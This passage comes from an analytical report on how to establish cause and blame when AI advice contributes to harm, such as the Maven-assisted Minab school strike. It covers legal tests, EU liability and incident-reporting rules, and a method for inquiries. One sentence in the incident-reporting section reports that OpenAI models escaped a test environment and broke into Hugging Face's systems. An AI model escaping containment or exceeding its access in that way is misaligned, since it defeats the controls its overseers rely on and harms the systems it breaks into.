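The answer also changes if we compare what happened with a better use of AI instead of with no AI. Albergotti argues that software could have found the school by comparing satellite images, or even through an internet search. Military experts told him that planners would have removed the site from the list if they had known it was a school. Maven's failure to flag the school could then pass the but-for test, even though its recommendation did not. However, commanders had reportedly bypassed other alerts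 and might have bypassed one about the school.

The old label is a much more likely but-for cause than Maven's recommendation. With a correct label, there would have been no apparent reason for Maven to recommend the building or for planners to attack it. The missed checks may also be but-for causes, since a specialist in civilian harm or a reviewer with recent images might have recognised the school. As in the Patriot case, there can be more than one but-for cause.

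### Records that could settle the question

The most useful record would be a dated target list from just before Maven made its recommendation. If that list already included the building as a first-day target, the strike would probably have happened without Maven. The other records below would help establish what Maven contributed and how people used it. The last column is partly inferred from each organisation's role.

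| Record | What it could establish | Probable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier target lists, with dates | Whether planners had already chosen the building | Central Command |
| The building's database entry, with its changes and alerts | Who could have known that the label was old | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Satellite images and requests to review them | Whether anyone checked the site before the strike | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency |
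| Maven's inputs, recommendation and ranking | Whether Maven used anything besides the old label | The military, possibly Palantir |
| Claude's instructions, source documents and replies | Whether Claude had any part in the recommendation | The military, possibly Palantir |
| Display and approval logs | What reviewers opened, and for how long | Central Command |
| Interviews with the people involved | What they thought Maven's recommendation meant | Central Command |

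If the inputs and the software version still exist, engineers could rerun Maven with the correct label. They could also keep the old label and add the newer satellite images to see whether Maven would have flagged a conflict. Neither test would show what the commanders would have done.

Few people can see these records. Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews and let only a handful of officers read them. A general from outside the command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command has held it since. A US official said it was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to publish it.

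### Targeting reviews since the strike

The military normally assesses an important strike in three stages. The first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its target, were complete within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, and Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. The US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it, but one of the sources said both could have happened at the same time.

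The sources connected the omission to an earlier dispute. In 2025, the agency had concluded from a third-stage review that US strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, which contradicted the president. The agency's director later lost his job. Skipping the review removed a second examination of the images by people outside Central Command. The Pentagon and Central Command have also restricted access to planning details that the armed services used to share, according to the sources, so analysts elsewhere are now less likely to notice a mistake in a target file.

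These changes affect how the military examines a strike afterwards and who can see the plans. It is not publicly known whether the military must now recheck old targets before an attack. In the summer, about two dozen Democratic senators wrote to the defence secretary and the head of Central Command, asking for an unclassified account of what went wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a repeat. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date by the 26th. As of the 23rd, the Pentagon had not announced one.

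## Assigning responsibility after an incident

Suppose the boarded ship turns out to be innocent and one of its crew breaks an arm during the search. An investigator may be able to show that the officer would not have boarded the ship without the classifier's flag, but that doesn't settle who should compensate the injured sailor or whether anyone should lose a job.

Blame also depends on duty, foresight and control. The analyst's honest and careful report may have heavily influenced the order, but the analyst would deserve no blame because writing it broke no duty. A vendor who knew that the classifier often mistook fishing boats for smugglers is more to blame than one who had no way of knowing. An officer with one minute to decide had less control than one who could have sent the drone back for another look. People can even be to blame without having influenced the decision. For example,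 a service could reasonably discipline a supervisor who skipped a required check that would have found nothing.

### Who should answer

The simplest view is that whoever makes the decision is responsible for all of it. In 2019, governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations endorsed the principle that accountability can't pass to machines. The best argument for this view is that officers who know beforehand that they will be held responsible have a strong reason to question the AI's flag, and can't excuse a bad order by blaming the AI.

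But this works only if the officer can question the flag. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide, had no link to the wider air picture, and had been trained to trust the system. A defender of the simple view could reply that a crew in that position should hold fire, or that commanders should never have put them there. The second reply is more convincing, but it moves much of the responsibility to the commanders.

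Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harms machines cause. We hold people responsible for a machine when they can control or at least predict what it does. A machine that keeps learning in use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so it would be unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He concluded that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be held responsible for a war crime that resulted from the machine's own decision. He ruled out the machine because nobody can punish it. Sparrow inferred that using such weapons would be wrong, since a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

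Critics reply that choosing to use an unpredictable machine carries a foreseeable risk. A commander who fires inaccurate artillery near a village is responsible for the shells that miss. Sparrow thought the comparison no longer applies once a weapon picks its own targets. The comparison fits the classifier better, because the classifier only advises.

A smaller gap remains even then. Suppose the vendor disclosed the error rate, the service trained its officers well, and the officer correctly calculated odds of 20 to 1. About one in every 21 ships boarded at those odds will be innocent. The sailor still has a broken arm, even though nobody did anything wrong. This is a good argument for compensating people without proof of fault, and the gap is less troubling than Sparrow's because compensation can close it without anyone being blamed.

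Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, had the opposite worry. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that someone does get blamed, but often it is the nearest operator. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

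The Tempe crash fits the pattern. Only the operator faced a criminal charge, although Uber had chosen to switch off Volvo's emergency braking and put one person in the car instead of two. The operator bore some of the blame, because she had been looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

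Others would therefore share responsibility among operators, developers and commanders. This fits the evidence from past incidents, where several changes could each have prevented the harm. Sharing responsibility also gives the people who design and buy systems a reason to fix them. The shares don't have to add up to one. Two people who each could have prevented an injury can both be fully responsible for it, just as two inputs can both have a degree of responsibility of 1. This is a reply to the usual objection that each person can blame the others, which the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands". Sharing seems the best of the four views, provided that somebody assigned the duties before the incident.

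### What each party should have known

In the 2024 blameworthiness model by Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, an AI passes uncertain cases to a person. The model also assigns responsibility for single errors.

| Would people alone have made the same error? | Did the AI pass the case to a person? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No (an "avoidable" error) | No | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on |
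| Yes (an "inevitable" error) | No | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on |
| Yes (an "inevitable" error) | Yes | The person |

In the middle row, the AI should have considered asking a person, even though asking would have changed nothing. Under the model, the AI's responsibility depends on what it should have assumed at the time, and it couldn't have known that the person would also get the case wrong.

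A test of the responsibility model used 5,863 chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. No doctors took part; a stronger neural network stood in for the doctor and a weaker one for the AI. Adding the weaker network lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.896 to 0.831. The system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and it had passed only 2 of the inevitable cases to the "doctor". The model therefore assigns 156 of the 158 errors (99%) to the AI and its designers, although leaving every case to the "doctor" would have prevented only 73 (46%). It assigns them the other 83 because it judges the AI by what the AI should have assumed.

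The model also reduces a system's blame if the system saves time or money. This may suit a hospital deciding whether to adopt the system, but an injured patient gains little from the hospital's savings. The paper also doesn't explain how to set the standard of knowledge in practice.

The boarding does not fit the table well because the officer makes every decision. The error counts as avoidable, so the officer bears no responsibility. That would be wrong if the officer had ignored a warning that the classifier fails in rough seas.

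Douer and Meyer offer a measure that does apply to the officer. They rate how reasonable an action was, given the information available at the time, as

e^U(action chosen) / e^U(best action)

where U is the expected benefit. Suppose boarding a smuggler is worth 1, boarding an innocent ship is worth −3, and leaving a ship alone is worth 0. These values match the officer's 75% threshold. At 20 to 1, boarding was the best action, so it scores 1 even though the ship was innocent.

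If the officer had only the flag and a summary that repeated it, the correct odds were 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%. The expected benefit of boarding was 0.44 × 1 − 0.56 × 3, or about −1.2, and boarding scores 0.29. But if the officer couldn't have known that the summary repeated the flag, the odds as they appeared that night were 3.2 to 1, and boarding scores 1. The result depends on whether the officer had a duty to know this, which the formula can't determine.

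The score is also somewhat arbitrary. Doubling all the values leaves the officer's threshold at 75% but lowers the score from 0.29 to 0.09.

### Three legal tests of cause

Courts ask about causation before they decide who pays, and they usually start with the but-for test. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had met their duty. In an English case from 1968, a hospital doctor negligently sent away a man with arsenic poisoning, but the hospital didn't have to pay because treatment would have come too late to save him. A sailor suing the vendor would compare the false flag with a correct output, while a sailor suing the service for poor training would compare the officer with a well-trained one. The test could give different answers for the two claims on the same facts.

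Courts sometimes use a looser test when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. In 1920, after two fires merged and burned a man's property, a Minnesota court held that the railway responsible for one of them was liable if that fire was a "substantial factor" in the damage. California's standard jury instructions still use the phrase and define it as more than a remote or trivial factor, which leaves much of the judgment to the jury.

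In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright built on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré to develop a more exact alternative, the *NESS* test. An input is a cause under this test if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that were all present and were together enough to produce the outcome.

A small change to the boarding example makes the tests give different results. Suppose the officer also had an anonymous tip with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. With all the evidence, the odds are 26 to 1. Without the classifier, they are now 3.25 to 1, which is enough to board.

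| Input | But-for cause before the tip | But-for cause with the tip | Substantial factor with the tip | NESS cause with the tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Yes | No | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Radar | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Analyst | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Tip | Not present | No | Probably not | Yes |

Because of a nearly worthless tip, the classifier is no longer a but-for cause, and no other input has become one. Under the NESS test, all four inputs are causes. The tip qualifies because the radar, the analyst and the tip were sufficient together, and the radar and the analyst would not have been sufficient without it. The test is good at identifying every contributor but doesn't measure how much each contributed. The substantial-factor test gives the most sensible answers here, but only because jurors can use their own sense of what matters.

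Criminal courts can be stricter. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man had died after taking several drugs, including heroin, and experts couldn't say that he would have lived without the heroin. The Supreme Court held that a heavier sentence for causing death required but-for causation.

The standard of proof matters as much as the test. In the replay example, there is a probability of about 85% that the flag changed the decision. A civil court that accepted this figure would treat the flag as a cause and award full damages, while one that awarded damages in proportion to probability would award 85% of them. A criminal court would very likely find the figure insufficient. Douer and Meyer add that expert witnesses using different statistical methods may reach different conclusions, which can confuse judges and juries.

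### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The sailor could therefore claim against the vendor without showing that anyone was careless.

The claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. The European Union has made this easier in several ways:

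- If the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

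The defendant can rebut each presumption. Claimants don't have to explain an AI system's inner workings to show that proof would be too difficult. A product that lacks legally required logging is also presumed defective, which gives vendors a reason to keep logs even where regulators rarely check.

A court might well presume that a false flag caused the sailor's injury. The vendor, rather than the sailor, would then have the hardest task, which is to reconstruct the officer's decision and show that the officer would have boarded anyway. But the best evidence about the officer, such as display logs, probably belongs to the coastguard, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

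A mistake by the officer would not reduce what the vendor owes the sailor. If the defect was in a component, such as a model the vendor bought from another company, both companies can be liable for the whole amount. They can then divide it between themselves under national law. Estimates of each component's influence are likely to matter most at that stage, after the sailor has received the money.

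The new rules cover only death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so a shipping company couldn't use them to claim for a damaged cargo vessel. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The previous rules, from 1985, still cover older products, but an old classifier that receives a substantial update, or changes substantially by learning in use, counts as a new product from that point.

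Each country must also write the directive into its own law, and many were late. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025), updated in August 2026, found that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and eight other countries had published bills. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

Whether a court can order a replay could depend on the country. Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to create new documents by compiling existing information, while Finland's limits such orders to evidence that already exists. Rerunning a model without the flag produces new evidence rather than compiling existing information, so neither draft clearly allows it.

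A separate directive would have covered claims based on fault. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, and centre-right members opposed them. The directive wouldn't have helped the sailor much, because its preamble excluded cases where an AI only advised a person who then acted. The stated grounds were that AI makes causation no harder to establish in such cases, though the evidence on how people use advice suggests otherwise.

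### Reporting serious incidents

The AI Act also requires companies to report some incidents to regulators. A reportable incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* describes the aim as creating an early warning system.

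The European Commission's draft guidance uses the but-for test for direct causes. One of its examples of an indirect cause, reported by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), is an AI that misreads a medical image and leads a physician to the wrong diagnosis. An AI that wrongly flags a vessel and leads an officer to board it seems to be the same kind of case. The draft was open for comment until 7 November 2025, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published a final version.

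The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Fifteen days is much too short for a full inquiry, so a report is only weak evidence that the AI caused the harm.

It isn't clear whether this duty applies yet. The Act's general application still began in August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements for high-risk systems, so a regulator could argue that it took effect then. A provider could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply.

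Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, described in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (act legal). The Commission has said that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that companies may not have to report similar incidents in the future. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

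Regulators can demand more than the report. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives national authorities access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and to its source code if other tests are insufficient. The AI Office can order companies under its supervision to explain their systems. These powers are for checking compliance with the Act and would not reveal what an officer had been thinking.

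### Commanders and states in war

Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine, called *command responsibility*, depends on duty, foresight and control, and doesn't require calculating how much the commander influenced the crimes.

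Command responsibility applies poorly to AI mistakes because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine can't commit one. A person who attacks a school honestly believing it is a barracks usually lacks the intent that a war crime requires. But commanders who plan an attack also have a direct duty to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and one who skipped that check because software had recommended the target could be personally at fault. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so a prosecution over Minab is unlikely there.

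States are separately responsible for what their armed forces do. A victim's government doesn't have to show which officer or machine made the mistake, because the conduct of the whole force counts as the state's own. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting liability. Nobody had to decide how much the Aegis combat system had contributed. Victims or their families can therefore be compensated even when the records are secret or missing, but only if the state agrees to pay or accepts a court's authority. These rules predate military AI and don't address it specifically.

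### Safety inquiries without blame

Aviation keeps accident investigations separate from proceedings that assign blame. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and excludes assigning blame or liability. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions from civil suits for damages, although the parties can use its factual records. Courts and prosecutors conduct their own inquiries.

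The main benefit of using investigators who can't punish anyone is that people are more honest with them. A pilot who misread an instrument, for example, has less reason to hide it. Investigators who don't have to find a culprit can also recommend changes to a display that met every legal standard, and they can list a factor without showing that it passes the but-for test, as the RAF board did after the loss of the Tornado.

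The separation has drawbacks. Victims may wait years for a second inquiry to decide who pays, and the evidence they need may be in confidential statements. The separation is also incomplete, because the public tends to read "probable cause" as a verdict. And it protects people much less from a criminal charge than from an unfavourable report, so someone in the Tempe operator's position still has reason to be careful about what they tell investigators.

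The US Air Force deals with this by running two investigations after a serious crash, a confidential one for safety and a legal one whose report the public can read. A coastguard could do the same. Both investigations would use the same logs, but only the safety investigation would see the confidential interviews.

### The order of an inquiry

An inquiry into the boarding could follow six steps. Investigators have already used most of them, though mainly on older systems and never all together in the incidents described here.

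| Step | Already tried | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure the records | The Aegis tapes and the Uber car's data | Freezing the exact model, settings and source documents |
| 2. Rebuild who saw what, and when | Vincennes and Tempe | Display logs for AI summaries |
| 3. Map shared sources | The Curveball inquiry, by hand | Tracing AI summaries back to their inputs |
| 4. Rerun the automated steps | The Uber simulations, and research on AI agents | Removing one AI output from a real operational decision |
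| 5. Test the human step | Interviews | Blind re-decision with and without the AI output |
| 6. Report a range with reasons | The RAF board's verbal degrees of confidence | Numerical ranges for an AI output's influence |

The first step, preserving the evidence, is urgent because logs expire and vendors update their models. Article 73 of the EU AI Act helps a little, since it requires providers to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Investigators should also take a written account from the officer before the officer sees the recordings, because people easily absorb what they see into their memories.

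The order also matters for the next steps. Investigators can't choose the right removal test until they know whether the summary repeated the flag, and can't prepare the files for step five until engineers have rerun the language model without the flag.

For the blind re-decision, the service would recruit officers who know nothing about the case. It would randomly give half of them the original file and the other half a version without the flag and with the rerun summary in place of the original summary. The service should mix the case in with several unrelated ones so that the officers can't guess which one went wrong.

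Suppose 16 of 20 officers board with the flag and 6 of 20 without it. Tian and Pearl's bounds then put the probability that the flag made the difference, for an officer who boarded, between

(0.8 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 63% and 0.7 / 0.8 = 88%

With so few officers, chance alone makes the difference of 50 percentage points very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 19 to 70. The result also describes officers in general rather than the one who gave the order. To learn about that officer, investigators could include disguised past cases in the officer's routine training and estimate how high the odds must be before the officer usually boards.

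In a similar forensic study from 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each had declared a match years earlier, but told them that the prints came from a well-known mistaken identification. The examiners had agreed to take part in a study but didn't know when it would happen. Only one of the five still called the prints a match. This shows that experts can re-decide a past case without knowing it, and that doing so can reveal an influence they would probably have denied. But the researchers tested misleading context, not AI advice, and five people are far too few to estimate how often such influence occurs.

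A good final report would state which test it used, what it assumed in place of the AI output, and what would change the answer. For the boarding, it might estimate a 60% to 90% probability that the flag changed the decision, and note that this would fall sharply if the officer's real threshold was 2 to 1. A single percentage would look more precise but hide the assumption that most affects the estimate.

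### Hindsight, secrecy and retired models

Investigators know the outcome, which affects their judgment of what people should have foreseen. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events with different endings. People rated an ending as more likely if they had read it, even when asked to answer as if they hadn't. Reminding a panel to avoid hindsight is therefore unlikely to be enough. It is safer to have people who don't know the outcomes judge the officer's order alongside orders for boardings that found smugglers. If they criticise those orders just as often, the problem is with the procedure rather than this officer.

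Secrecy mainly affects who can check the result. The EU's product liability rules let a court protect trade secrets by restricting access to documents and hearings or by releasing redacted copies. A coastguard could similarly let an independent investigator with a security clearance see everything and publish the method, the assumptions and the range without naming the sources. Readers would still have to trust the investigator, but they could see what the investigator claims to have tested.

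Retired models are a newer problem, since they may no longer be available to rerun. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which would make some reruns possible years later. An outside investigator would still need the company's cooperation and the original settings and documents. If the model is gone, engineers can use a substitute, but they should first test it on other saved inputs from the same period. If it matches the retired model's recorded output in 95 of 100 cases, it provides fairly good evidence of what the original would have done. A match in only 60 cases is too weak, and the investigator should leave the rerun out of the range and explain why.
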